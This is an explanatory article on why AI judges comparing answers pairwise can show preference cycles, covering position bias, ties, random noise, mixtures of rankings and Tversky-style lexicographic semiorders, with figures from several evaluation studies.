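# When evaluating on several criteria makes a judge's preferences cycle

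## Preference cycles and how AI judges compare answers

An AI judge is a language model that evaluates answers, usually answers that other language models wrote. Its prompt contains a question, one or more answers and often a rubric, a written list of criteria. The judge either picks the better answer or gives a score. Developers rely on AI judges because many tasks, such as writing a cover letter, have no single correct answer, and human graders are slow and expensive.

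An AI judge that compares three answers two at a time may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, a pattern called a preference cycle. Researchers have studied such cycles in human choice since the 1950s. One of their explanations is that people compare options on one criterion at a time, such as price and then quality, without forming an overall value for each option. The same explanation might fit AI judges, since they also usually apply several criteria, such as accuracy and clarity. But cycles can also have causes unrelated to criteria, and distinguishing these causes takes some care.

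### Two ways to ask for a verdict

In pairwise judging, the judge sees two answers in one prompt and picks the better one. In separate scoring, also called "pointwise" or "absolute" scoring, the judge sees one answer and gives it a number. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, used both methods on the same material. For pairwise judging, they told the judge to check two responses against a list of formatting instructions and output A or B for the better response, or C for a tie. They ran each pair in both orders and combined the results. For separate scoring, they told the judge to make the same check on a single response, then score it from 1 to 7.

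AI judges' verdicts change depending on whether they compare two answers directly or score each one separately. In one experiment, Tripathi and colleagues rewrote the losing answer of each pair to make it more assertive, wordy or flattering without improving it. The preference flipped in about 35% of cases under pairwise judging and 9% under separate scoring. In another experiment, both answers followed every instruction, so a tie was the right result. The four judges gave equal scores 85 to 93% of the time when scoring separately, but declared a tie in only 2 to 7% of pairwise comparisons.

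Separate scores also tie when the answers really do differ, which weakens the case for using them. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tests whether judges can recognise the appropriate use of what a system knows about a user, using pairs of one right and one wrong response. Separate scores tied on 35.9% of those pairs, while pairwise judging picked the right response 89.0% of the time. *TrustJudge* (2025) also documents cases in which the two formats disagree outright, with the lower-scored answer winning the direct comparison.

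### Ranking models and training them

Much AI judging is done to rank language models. If every model is compared with every other, the number of comparisons grows quickly. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) compared every pair of 22 models on 750 questions, which took 173,250 comparisons per judge. Popular benchmarks such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard therefore compare each model with a single baseline model and rank the models by how often they beat it.

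AI judges also provide rewards for reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several responses to the same prompt and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Here too, the number of pairs is a problem. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a technical report from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes training with 16 responses per prompt, which form 120 pairs. Instead of comparing them all, NVIDIA arranged the responses in a circle and had the judge compare each one only with the next, for 16 comparisons. In each comparison, the judge gave both responses a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, with a separate ranking score to break ties. A response's basic reward was the average of its scores from its two comparisons, so it could depend on which responses were next to it in the circle.

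NVIDIA later stopped comparing responses in a circle. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the judge now compares every response with one fixed response from another model, Gemma 4 31B-it, and the reward is the mean of the scores on the rubric's items rather than one overall score.

### What a cycle costs

Preferences are transitive if preferring A to B and B to C implies preferring A to C. A cycle violates transitivity and leaves no best answer among those in it. Voting theory calls an option that beats every other head to head the Condorcet winner, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) applies the term to AI responses. There is no Condorcet winner within a cycle, so whichever answer a developer keeps, the judge prefers one of the discarded ones.

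A cycle also makes rankings depend on the baseline. Suppose the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and a benchmark uses A as its baseline. C beats A and B loses to it, so the ranking is C, A, B. The ranking becomes A, B, C with B as the baseline, and B, C, A with C as the baseline. Each answer comes first once and last once. A benchmark with a single baseline can't reveal the cycle, because it never compares the other two answers with each other.

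Real benchmarks average over hundreds of questions, which dilutes the effect but doesn't make rankings stable. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, ranked 20 models on AlpacaEval questions, using each model as the baseline in turn. Only 20% of the models kept the same position in all 20 rankings. But the models' average win rates contained no cycle, so an unstable ranking alone is poor evidence of one. A baseline can also mislead simply because it is too strong. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues used o3 as the baseline, it beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 questions, so those questions provided almost no information about how the others compared. The choice of baseline mattered about as much as the choice of judge.

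Automated improvement is where a cycle does the plainest damage. *TAME* (2026) concerns systems that repeatedly propose a new version of themselves and keep it if it passes a test. It gives an example with three versions and three categories of task:

| Version | Category 1 | Category 2 | Category 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

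A rule that keeps whichever version leads in more categories will replace A with B, B with C, and C with A, forever. Each replacement counts as an improvement, but every three lead back to A. A rule that requires a strictly higher average accepts none of these changes, because all three versions have the same average.

### Why one number per answer rules cycles out

The average works because it is a single number attached to each version. Call the number v, and suppose the judge always prefers the answer with the higher v. If it prefers A to B, then v(A) > v(B). If it prefers B to C, then v(B) > v(C). It follows that v(A) > v(C), and C cannot beat A. The same point in terms of margins:

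[v(A) − v(B)] + [v(B) − v(C)] + [v(C) − v(A)] = 0

Each value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum is zero. In a cycle all three brackets would have to be positive, and three positive numbers cannot add up to zero. This holds for any v, such as a gut-feeling score out of ten or a weighted total over a rubric.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses this sum as a test. If the margins around a loop don't cancel, no single reward score can reproduce them. This test is stricter than a search for cycles. In one example from Xu and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo beat GPT-4o half the time, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus at a rate of 0.68. If each model had one fixed strength, GPT-4-Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus at a rate of 0.68, but the actual rate was 0.72. These margins fail the test even though the models' order is consistent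 and contains no cycle.

The argument assumes that an answer's value, v, stays the same whichever answer it is compared with. So if a judge really does consistently prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, fixed values cannot explain its verdicts. An answer's value must instead depend on which answer it is compared with.

Comparing every answer with a fixed baseline gives each answer one number, so the resulting ranking cannot cycle. But that number measures how the answer did against one particular rival, and a different rival might have produced a different order. The judge's cycles remain, but the benchmark no longer makes the comparisons that would reveal them. Scoring each answer separately removes the rival from the prompt, but this rules out cycles only if each answer keeps its score. If the judge rescored an answer for every comparison, random variation alone could produce a cycle.

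### When the verdict changes from run to run

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a vote for A on one run and for B on the next. A single cycle is therefore weak evidence that a judge's preferences are cyclic. If a judge decided all three comparisons among three answers by coin flip, two of the eight possible outcomes would be cycles, so it would cycle on about a quarter of all triples.

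The obvious remedy is to repeat each comparison and take the majority choice. Let P(A over B) be the probability that the judge picks A over B. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that P(A over C) be at least one half whenever P(A over B) and P(B over C) are both at least one half. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, tested this condition on Meta's Llama models with choices between gambles. They note that it holds exactly when fixed values exist that match the majority choices, which is the one-number argument applied to majorities.

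Unfortunately a chooser can fail this test without ever having had a cyclic preference. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, tell the story of a student who lets his adviser choose between two meeting places each time they meet. Over many meetings she picks A over B two thirds of the time, B over C two thirds of the time, and C over A two thirds of the time. The student starts to doubt her rationality. In fact she teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearer place:

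| Day | Her ranking | A over B? | B over C? | C over A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A, B, C | yes | yes | no |
| Wednesday | B, C, A | no | yes | yes |
| Friday | C, A, B | yes | no | yes |
| Share of days | | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Each day's ranking is transitive, and the cycle appears only when the days are pooled. In this mixture of orderings, the chooser draws one of several transitive rankings on each occasion and follows it. Condorcet found the same paradox with three voters instead of three days. An AI judge would behave similarly if it graded like a strict fact-checker on some runs and like a reader who wants clear prose on others.

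Mixtures can't produce just any pattern, though. Every ranking that puts A above B and B above C must also put A above C, so A must rank above C at least as often as the other two orderings occur together. Two events with probabilities p and q must occur together with probability at least p + q − 1. Putting these facts together gives the triangle inequality:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

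The adviser's choices give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, exactly at the limit. Regenwetter and colleagues contrast her with a second adviser who picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C only 70% of the time. These choices look far more sensible and satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, but no mixture of rankings can produce them, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1. Weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality are therefore separate conditions, and neither implies the other. With up to five options and no ties allowed, a set of choice probabilities fits some mixture of rankings exactly when every triple satisfies the triangle inequality.

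If the judge must always choose, P(A over C) equals 1 − P(C over A), so the inequality implies that the three win rates around a cycle add up to at most 2. A mixture of rankings therefore cannot produce a cycle in which each answer beats the next more than two thirds of the time. A judge that repeats the same cycle in nine runs out of ten is well past that limit. The limit assumes that the judge draws its rankings in the same proportions whichever pair it sees. If the pair influences which ranking applies, the value of an answer depends on its rival after all.

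### Four candidate causes

Of the possible causes of cycles, random error is the hardest to keep out of the data. Regenwetter and colleagues warn that small samples readily produce artificial majority cycles when choices are near 50/50. A judge's choices will be near 50/50 when two answers are close in quality. Running each pair more times reduces the problem.

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. A judge that leans towards the first answer will pick A from the pair A–B, B from B–C and C from C–A, which forms a cycle. NVIDIA's circle of 16 responses has the same layout, so a judge that always took the first response would prefer each one to the next all the way round. This is one reason to run each pair in both orders, as NVIDIA did. Position bias can't explain every cycle, because Xu and colleagues still found some with GPT-4-Turbo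 as the judge on questions where all three of its preferences stayed the same after the positions were swapped. They guessed that the remaining cycles came from hidden comparison criteria that work like rock-paper-scissors, but did not test this.

Mixtures of orderings have more direct support. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven models compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and isotopes, showing every pair in both orders and with four wordings. The inconsistencies were larger than independent noise around a single ranking could explain, and a statistical model with several rankings often predicted unseen pairs better than one with a single ranking. These results are good evidence against independent noise alone, but much weaker evidence for mixtures over criterion-by-criterion comparison, which Chawla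 and colleagues mention as a rival explanation but did not fit to the data. They also concede that correlated errors could look like a mixture.

In criterion-by-criterion comparison, a judge compares two answers on each criterion and then combines the results, without giving either answer an overall value. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) recounts the mathematician Kenneth May's 1954 observation that preferences built from several features are often nontransitive. The preferences among the three versions in the *TAME* example cycle for this reason. Such a cycle needs no randomness or change of ranking between runs, so it can hold every time, exceeding the two-thirds limit on mixtures. A judge with a strong position bias can also repeat a cycle consistently, so a stable cycle suggests criterion-by-criterion comparison only if it remains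 when the answers swap places.

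## How often AI judges cycle, and how much comes from order, near-ties and noise

Published rates of preference cycles among AI judges range from 0% to 67%. These rates are hard to interpret without their definitions, because some researchers count triples of answers and others count whole documents, and they differ on whether a contradiction that involves a tie counts as a cycle.

### Cycles and ties on AlpacaEval

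In 2025 Xu and colleagues had two now-old OpenAI models, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, judge answers to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval. For each instruction they took answers from three different models, and they used four such trios of models, chosen to vary how closely matched the answers were. The judge compared every pair of answers four times, twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the probabilities it gave to each answer. An average between 0.475 and 0.525 counted as a tie.

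Allowing ties changes what counts as a violation of transitivity. Three comparisons with three possible outcomes each give 27 combinations, and 13 of them fit some ranking with ties. Of the other 14, only two are cycles. The remaining 12 involve at least one tie, for example when A beats B and B beats C but A and C tie. Xu and colleagues counted all of these as non-transitive. They also repeated the count without the tie band, which leaves only true cycles:

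| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo, all violations | GPT-4-Turbo, cycles only | GPT-3.5-Turbo, all violations | GPT-3.5-Turbo, cycles only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B (far apart) | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet (last two close) | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
| Yi-34B, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B (first two close) | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
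| Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 (all close) | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

GPT-4-Turbo was non-transitive on about 4% to 8% of instructions, and GPT-3.5-Turbo on about 21% to 23%. Most of these cases involved ties. The two judges hardly differed in how often they produced true cycles, and GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weaker judge, produced fewer on the most closely matched trio.

GPT-3.5-Turbo's ties came from position bias, which made its preferences average close to 0.5 across the two answer orders. Xu and colleagues suspect that its remaining preferences followed other fixed biases, such as favouring longer answers. A bias towards length can't produce a cycle, because it ranks all answers by a single number. A low cycle rate therefore doesn't show that a judge is good.

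### Which cycles depend on order

Xu and colleagues then classed an instruction as consistent if the judge favoured the same answer in both orders for all three pairs, and ambiguous otherwise. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, more than 96% of instructions were ambiguous. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and the closest trio of models, 217 were consistent and 588 were ambiguous. The ambiguous group contained 67 violations, 22 of them true cycles, while the consistent group contained one violation, a true cycle.

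That case matters because criterion-by-criterion comparison could explain it but position bias can't. Still, one case in 217 is very weak evidence, and with only two calls per order it could be chance.

The sorting may also hide cycles that have nothing to do with position, so there could be more than one. It sets aside 73% of the instructions, and these tend to be the ones with closely matched answers. If a judge's real preferences form a cycle with small margins, a modest position bias is enough to flip one of the verdicts and move the instruction into the ambiguous group.

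A further experiment suggests that position bias doesn't cause all the cycles. When Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to reason in writing before giving its verdict, the number of consistent instructions rose from 217 to 301, but the number of true cycles also rose, from 23 to 47. If position bias were the only cause, cycles should have become rarer. The researchers suggest that written reasoning brings out the judge's own criteria, which may not be transitive. I'm cautious about this explanation because written reasoning can also vary from call to call, and that alone could add cycles.

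Averaging over both orders removes many violations. Compared with putting the answers in random positions, it cut GPT-4-Turbo's violations by 17% to 44%. With a single call per pair, the models' overall win rates contained one cycle, in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. Averaging over both orders, with four calls per pair, removed it.

### Rates per triple and per document

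The 67% figure comes from *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026), which tested four judges on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings, using eight summaries for each of 30 documents. The judges compared every pair three times on one criterion at a time (coherence, consistency, fluency or relevance). They had to answer A or B, so there were no ties. Depending on the judge and the criterion, 0.8% to 4.1% of triples were cycles, but 33% to 67% of documents had at least one.

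Both figures can be right because eight summaries form 56 triples, which gives each document 56 chances to contain a cycle. The lowest rate, 0.8%, belongs to Llama 3.1 70B on coherence. If its cycles were spread independently, the share of documents with at least one would be:

1 − (1 − 0.008)^56 ≈ 36%

The actual share was 33%. The same formula gives 90% for Mistral Small on coherence, where 4.1% of triples were cycles. Only 50% of documents had a cycle, because the cycles were concentrated in fewer documents.

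Some concentration is unavoidable, because a single odd verdict can create several cycles. Suppose a judge ranks eight summaries consistently, except that it prefers the last to the first. That one verdict creates six cycles, one for each summary in between.

Mistral Small's worst document had 17 cycles among its 56 triples. To see how bad that is, it helps to know the maximum. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use a classical formula that counts cycles from the number of wins alone. Every triple without a cycle has exactly one answer that beats the other two. An answer with s wins plays that role in s(s − 1)/2 triples, so subtracting these from the total leaves the cycles. Cycles are most numerous when wins are spread as evenly as possible, which for eight answers means four with 4 wins and four with 3:

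56 − (4 × 6 + 4 × 3) = 20

The count of 17 is close to the maximum of 20 and above the 14 that coin flips would produce on average, so Mistral Small's verdicts on that document were no more orderly than coin flips.

These cycles count against the idea that judges cycle because they trade criteria off against each other, since Gupta and Kumar's judges considered only one criterion at a time. A simpler explanation is that the summaries were hard to tell apart. Gupta and Kumar note that SummEval's summaries are uniformly fluent, and Llama 3.1 70B cycled on 3.3% of triples for fluency, about four times its rate for coherence. Trade-offs are still possible, because fluency might itself have several aspects, such as grammar and rhythm.

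Gupta and Kumar don't report swapping the summaries' positions, and not swapping them could have raised or lowered their cycle rates. If the prompt always showed the summaries in list order, a judge that always picked the first one shown would rank them in that order, with no cycles. With other arrangements, the same bias can create cycles.

### When only order-independent verdicts count

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) did swap positions in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*. They had four models summarise 200 science articles from the Guardian. They held each summary to about a tenth of its article's length, because longer summaries had been winning 74% of the comparisons in which order made no difference. Four judges (DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120b) then picked the better summary overall and could not declare a tie.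 Each judge was tested with two prompt layouts, with the article either before or after the summaries, which makes eight settings.

Swapping the order of the summaries changed the winner in 24% to 53% of pairs. The direction of the bias depended largely on where the article appeared, and in seven of the eight settings the judge favoured the summary next to it. DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first summary in both orders for 52% of pairs when the article came first, but for only 7% when the article came last.

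Zarei and colleagues looked for cycles only in triples where all three pairs had the same winner in both orders. In each setting, between 117 and 365 of the 800 triples qualified. Across all eight settings, 13 of the 2,032 qualifying triples (0.6%) were cycles. Four settings had none, and the highest rate was 1.7% (6 of 352), for GPT-OSS-120b with the article first.

Unlike Gupta and Kumar's judges, these could weigh several criteria, and their preferences still rarely cycled. But the filter discards more than half the triples in every setting, which could hide cycles, as Xu and colleagues' sorting could. The samples are also small. Zarei and colleagues point out that finding no cycles among 117 triples is still compatible with a true rate of about 2.5%.

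### Close pairs

Cycles are most common when answers are close in quality, and random error alone would produce this pattern. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into rankings, gives each answer a fixed strength θ and assumes that

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

Under this model, the odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C equally often, the odds are 4 to 1 for each pair, so A beats C with odds of 16 to 1, or about 94% of the time. With one verdict per pair, this judge would produce a cycle 7.5% of the time even though its values are fixed. The cycle rate would be 2% if the first two rates were 90%, and 25% if the three answers were equal. Noise of this kind is enough to produce cycle rates like those of Gupta and Kumar.

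Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, tested how judges behave on close pairs, using 200 school texts that teachers had compared for ease of reading and 200 student essays that people had graded. Six small judges from three model families compared the texts in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict after the swap for 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the furthest quarter. The other judges showed the same pattern on both sets.

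The rate of true cycles was 0.0% for all six judges on both sets of texts, but contradictions involving ties occurred in 3.6% to 29.3% of triples. In most of these, A tied with B and B tied with C, but A and C did not tie. This needn't be a mistake, because the differences between A and B and between B and C may each be too small for a judge to detect but add up to one it can.

Brocai and Becker argue that errors on close pairs do little harm to a ranking. For example, Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict on only 22% of pairs of school texts when their order was swapped, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet the two judges' rankings matched the teachers' about equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. Gemma-3-4B's consistent verdicts were mostly about texts far apart in difficulty, and these were enough to recover much of the ranking.

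Zarei and colleagues had no human quality ratings, so they could not test closeness in Brocai and Becker's sense. They measured how similar summaries were in content and wording, and two similar summaries can differ in quality if one gets a key fact wrong. The summaries on which their judges changed their verdicts had an average similarity of 0.876, against 0.868 for the others, but this small gap does not necessarily conflict with Brocai and Becker's result.

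### Where the 85–90% figure comes from

Brocai and Becker also repeat a claim, which they credit to *TrustJudge*, that 85–90% of transitivity violations are due to ties. The range comes from two judges in one model family, Llama 3.1 8B (84.6%) and Llama 3.1 70B (89.9%). These percentages are the share of violations in which A ties with B and B ties with C, but A and C do not tie.

*TrustJudge* labels the remaining 15.4% and 10.1% "circular", but its definition also covers cases where A beats B, B beats C, and C ties with A. True cycles therefore make up at most 10% to 15% of the violations, and the share involving ties may be higher than the claim suggests.

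The ties are also ambiguous. *TrustJudge* recorded a tie when a judge declared one, but also whenever a verdict changed with the presentation order. Some of these ties therefore reflect position bias, and the figure doesn't show how many come from near-equal quality and how many from order effects.

This helps explain why descriptions of the problem differ so much. *Who can we trust?* (2026) cites *TrustJudge* and other work as evidence of a "pervasive cycle inconsistency problem". Contradictions are common among AI judges' verdicts, but cycles are much rarer than contradictions overall.

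### Getting a ranking out of cyclic verdicts

Developers who need a ranking usually resolve cycles without explaining them. One method is to fit the Bradley–Terry model, choosing the strengths that make the observed verdicts most likely. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time, with equally many comparisons of each pair. The fitted order is A, B, C, because A has the most wins and C the fewest. The model predicts that A will beat C about two times in three, although C won most of their comparisons, and treats the mismatch as noise.

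Xu and colleagues compared every pair of their 20 models and ranked them this way. After a correction for answer length, the correlation with a ranking based on human votes was 96.4%, compared with 95.0% for AlpacaEval's single-baseline ranking. This is weak evidence that resolving cycles helps, because the models' overall win rates contained no cycles, and comparing each model with 19 others instead of one would improve a ranking anyway. *Who can we trust?* extends the approach to several judges and estimates how reliable each judge's comparisons are.

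Graph cleaning represents each verdict as an arrow from the preferred answer to the one it beat, then reverses as few arrows as possible to remove all loops. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measures a judge's incoherence with a similar count, the smallest number of verdicts that must change to give a valid order with ties allowed. In a simple three-way cycle, reversing any one arrow is enough, but each choice puts a different answer first. Unless some verdicts are stronger than others, the choice is arbitrary.

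Gupta and Kumar found that graph cleaning didn't reliably bring rankings closer to human ones. Compared with ranking by win rate, it improved agreement for one judge, reduced it for another and made no difference for the other two. Each change amounted to swapping one pair of the eight summarising systems. They conclude that the cycles are sparse noise, but changes this small can't show whether the cycles are noise or real preferences.

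Both methods treat cycles as errors. If C beat A by chance, reversing that verdict probably corrects it, and more runs would confirm the correction. But if the judge reaches all three verdicts by applying a stable rule to several criteria, more runs will reproduce the cycle, and the ranking will contradict one of the judge's settled preferences.

### What remains to be explained

Few cycles remain when researchers set aside ties and order-dependent verdicts. One remains among Xu and colleagues' 217 consistent instructions, 13 remain among Zarei and colleagues' 2,032 triples, and none show up in Brocai and Becker's rates. Chance could account for all of them, since Zarei and colleagues ran each order only once and Xu and colleagues only twice. Rerunning the surviving triples many times would show whether the cycles are stable. Even a stable cycle could come from a quirk in how the judge reads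 one pair of texts rather than a general rule about criteria.

Judges may also be comparing answers criterion by criterion even if they rarely cycle. The rule in the *TAME* example picks whichever answer is ahead on more criteria. With three criteria, it cycles only if they rank the three answers in rotation, as they did there. If the criteria were unrelated, this would happen in 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or about 5.6% of triples. In practice, an answer that is better on one criterion is often better on others too, which would make cycles rarer still. A proper test for this rule therefore needs answers whose strengths rotate, rather than ordinary benchmark answers.

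The contradictions involving ties are far more common, and a judge with fixed values could produce them by missing small differences. But a judge that ignores small differences on its main criterion and then decides on the next one can also produce true cycles.

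## Lexicographic semiorders: ignoring small differences on the main criterion

A judge using a lexicographic semiorder gives priority to the most important criterion and ignores small differences. Together these two rules can make the judge's preferences cycle, though neither does so by itself.

### Differences too small to count

Theories of preference generally assumed that indifference is transitive, so that someone indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, must also be indifferent between A and C. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, dropped this assumption. Luce's example, as *Measurement-Theoretic Foundation of Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* quotes it, is a person who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. The person faces 401 cups, the first with one cube of sugar and each of the others with a hundredth of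 a cube more than the one before. Neighbouring cups taste the same, so the person has no preference between them. If indifference were transitive, the person would also have no preference between the first cup and the last, which has five cubes.

Luce called this kind of preference a semiorder. In its simplest form, each option x has a value f(x), and there is a fixed threshold σ:

x is preferred to y when f(x) > f(y) + σ

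A semiorder can't cycle, because if A beats B by more than σ and B beats C by more than σ, then A beats C by more than 2σ. Only the ties are intransitive, and most of the contradictions that Brocai and Becker found among AI judges involve intransitive ties.

### Adding an order of importance

"Lexicographic" refers to dictionary order, in which the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same. A strictly lexicographic judge picks the more accurate answer and considers clarity only if the accuracy scores are equal. This gives a single fixed ranking, so it can't cycle either, but it lets even a tiny difference in accuracy override clarity. Manzini and Mariotti (2012), in *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, give the example of a house buyer who cares most about price. Hardly any such buyer would give up a much better neighbourhood to save a few dollars.

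Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, avoided this rigidity by applying Luce's threshold to the most important criterion. For any number of criteria, the rule takes three inputs: the two answers' scores on each criterion, the order of importance, and a threshold for each criterion. It then works as follows:

1. Compare the answers on the most important criterion.
2. If the difference is greater than the threshold, pick the answer with the higher score and stop.
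3. Otherwise, move to the next criterion and repeat step 2.
4. If no criteria are left, declare a tie or pick at random.

The output is the preferred answer or a tie. Criteria after the stopping point have no influence, so an answer with a large enough lead on accuracy wins even if it is almost unreadable.

Suppose a judge compares two answers on accuracy first but ignores differences of 1 point or less. If the accuracy scores are that close, the judge picks the clearer answer, however small the difference in clarity.

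| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 9 |
| B | 7 | 7 |
| C | 8 | 5 |

A and B differ by only 1 point on accuracy, so the judge compares them on clarity and prefers A. The judge prefers B to C for the same reason. But A and C differ by 2 points on accuracy, so the judge prefers C. These scores are Tversky's example with a constant added to each column.

A judge that followed the rule exactly would repeat this cycle on every run and in both orders.

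### When the rule cycles

The rule produces a cycle only when the threshold is at least 1 point and less than 2. If the judge counted every difference in accuracy, it would rank the answers C, B, A. If it ignored differences of up to 2 points, clarity would decide every comparison and the ranking would be A, B, C.

With three answers and two criteria, a cycle requires all of the following:

- The least accurate answer is within the threshold of the middle one, and so is the most accurate.
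- The most accurate answer leads the least accurate by more than the threshold.
- Clarity ranks the answers in exactly the reverse order.

If accuracy also decided one of the neighbouring pairs, one answer would win both of its comparisons or lose both, so it couldn't be part of a cycle. If accuracy decided no pairs, the ranking would follow clarity. With more than two criteria, a cycle is possible even when accuracy decides no pairs, because the second criterion may have a threshold of its own.

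The rule also predicts the direction of the cycle. The judge prefers the clearer answer when two answers are close on accuracy, and the more accurate one when they are far apart. Random errors would produce cycles in both directions, so when the scores are known, the direction helps show whether the judge is following the rule.

Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Testing transitivity of preferences using linked designs*, apply the same reasoning to five gambles. The first offers a 50% chance of $100. Each later gamble pays $4 less than the one before but has a 4-point higher chance of winning, so the last offers a 66% chance of $84. Someone might compare the chances of winning first, and the prizes only if the chances are too close to decide. If a 4-point difference is enough to decide, this person's ranking is transitive. If even 16 points is not enough, the ranking is also transitive, but in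 the opposite order. If the difference needed is somewhere in between, the person prefers each gamble to the next but prefers the last to the first.

Even a judge that always followed the rule would rarely cycle on ordinary answers. Suppose that accuracy scores are spread evenly over the scale and unrelated to clarity, and that the threshold is a fraction t of the scale, up to one half. The two conditions on accuracy then hold with probability 3t² − 4t³, and clarity reverses the order one time in six:

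share of triples that cycle = (3t² − 4t³) / 6

That is about 0.4% if the threshold is a tenth of the scale, and it never exceeds 4.2%. So the 0.6% rate that Zarei and colleagues found is compatible with this rule.

### How ignored differences add up

Tversky illustrates the problem with a car buyer who plans to buy the basic model for $2,089. Power steering brings the price to $2,167, which seems a negligible difference. A radio adds $47 and power brakes add $64, and the buyer accepts these too. The fully equipped car costs $2,593. The buyer may then prefer the basic model, because the extras together aren't worth $504, though each one seemed worth its price.

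The same thing could happen to an answer that a system revises repeatedly. Suppose each revision makes the answer clearer but lowers its accuracy by 1 point, and the judge in the example accepts each one. After four revisions, the answer has lost 4 points of accuracy and the judge would prefer the original, but the system never makes that comparison. Tversky points out that people miss their own cycles for the same reason. After choosing y over x and then z over y, they seldom go back to compare z with x.

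The order of comparisons can also determine the winner. In a knockout among A, B and C, the answer left out of the first comparison always wins. If the judge compares A with B first, A wins and then loses to C, but if the judge starts with B and C, B wins and then loses to A.

### Why someone might use the rule

One reason to ignore small differences is that measurements are noisy. Tversky describes an employer who cares far more about intelligence than experience but knows that IQ scores are not perfectly reliable. The employer treats candidates within 3 points of each other as equally bright and hires the more experienced one. This is sensible up to a point, but a small lead is still some evidence. The rule gives it no weight, yet lets a slightly larger lead decide the choice.

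The employer could also ignore small differences without risking a cycle by sorting candidates into fixed IQ bands and comparing the bands. But two candidates a single point apart may then fall into different bands.

The rule also saves effort. Comparing two candidates' intelligence is easier than working out how much experience would make up for a given difference in intelligence, and the judge often doesn't have to consider experience at all. Tversky thought the rule may usually approximate a person's true preferences closely, and doubted that using it was necessarily irrational. The rule fails on options designed to exploit it, such as those in Tversky's experiments.

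### The priority heuristic

Tversky's rule leaves the order of the criteria and the thresholds open. Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2006), in *The Priority Heuristic*, fixed both for choices between gambles. When each gamble has at most two outcomes and neither can lose money, the steps are:

1. Compare the minimum gains. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest gain on offer, choose the gamble with the higher minimum.
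2. Otherwise, compare the probabilities of the minimum gains. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, choose the gamble with the lower probability.
3. Otherwise, choose the gamble with the higher maximum gain.

The heuristic rounds the threshold in its first step to a number such as 10, 20, 50 or 100. In a choice between 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000, a tenth of 4,000 is 400, which rounds to 500. The minimum gains are 3,000 and 0, so the heuristic picks the certain 3,000. Dividing both chances of winning by four leaves a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. Both minimum gains are now 0, and the chances of winning nothing differ by only 5 points, so the heuristic picks the 4,000. Most people switch in the same way, although expected utility theory, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability, doesn't allow it.

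Brandstätter and colleagues argue that people can choose well without trading one criterion off against another, because rules that stop at the first decisive reason can predict as accurately as rules that weigh and add up all the reasons. They limit their heuristic to difficult choices, which excludes those where one gamble is better in every respect or the gambles' average payoffs are very different.

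The heuristic's thresholds are fixed, so it makes definite predictions about cycles. Its 10-point threshold lies between the 4 and 16 points in Birnbaum and Bahra's gambles, so it predicts a cycle there. How accurately it describes human choice is disputed. In *Testing the Generalizability of the Priority Heuristic to Two-Stage Decision Making Tasks*, Fisher, Larue and Schmidt (2025) doubt that it extends to gambles played in two stages.

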